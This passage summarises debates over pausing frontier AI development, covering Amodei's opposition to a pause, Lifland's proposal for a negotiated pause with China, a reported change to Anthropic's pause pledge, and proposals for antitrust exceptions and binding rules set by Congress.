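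Other critics want a complete stop. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland argues that making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an American slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

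In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wants Amodei to state whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one. Zvi also reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

Companies can also abandon voluntary measures under competitive pressure. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Diario TI describes the company's new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Companies could avoid this pressure by slowing down together, but such an agreement may count as a cartel under antitrust law. Amodei therefore wants governments to allow limited antitrust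 exceptions for cooperation on safety.

Amodei also wants Congress to make the rules binding. The EU AI Act shows how slow legislation can be, and a law with fixed numbers might be out of date before it took effect. Under his proposal, an agency could lengthen the waiting period without a new law, so the response delay would depend on how quickly its staff could recognise faster growth and act.
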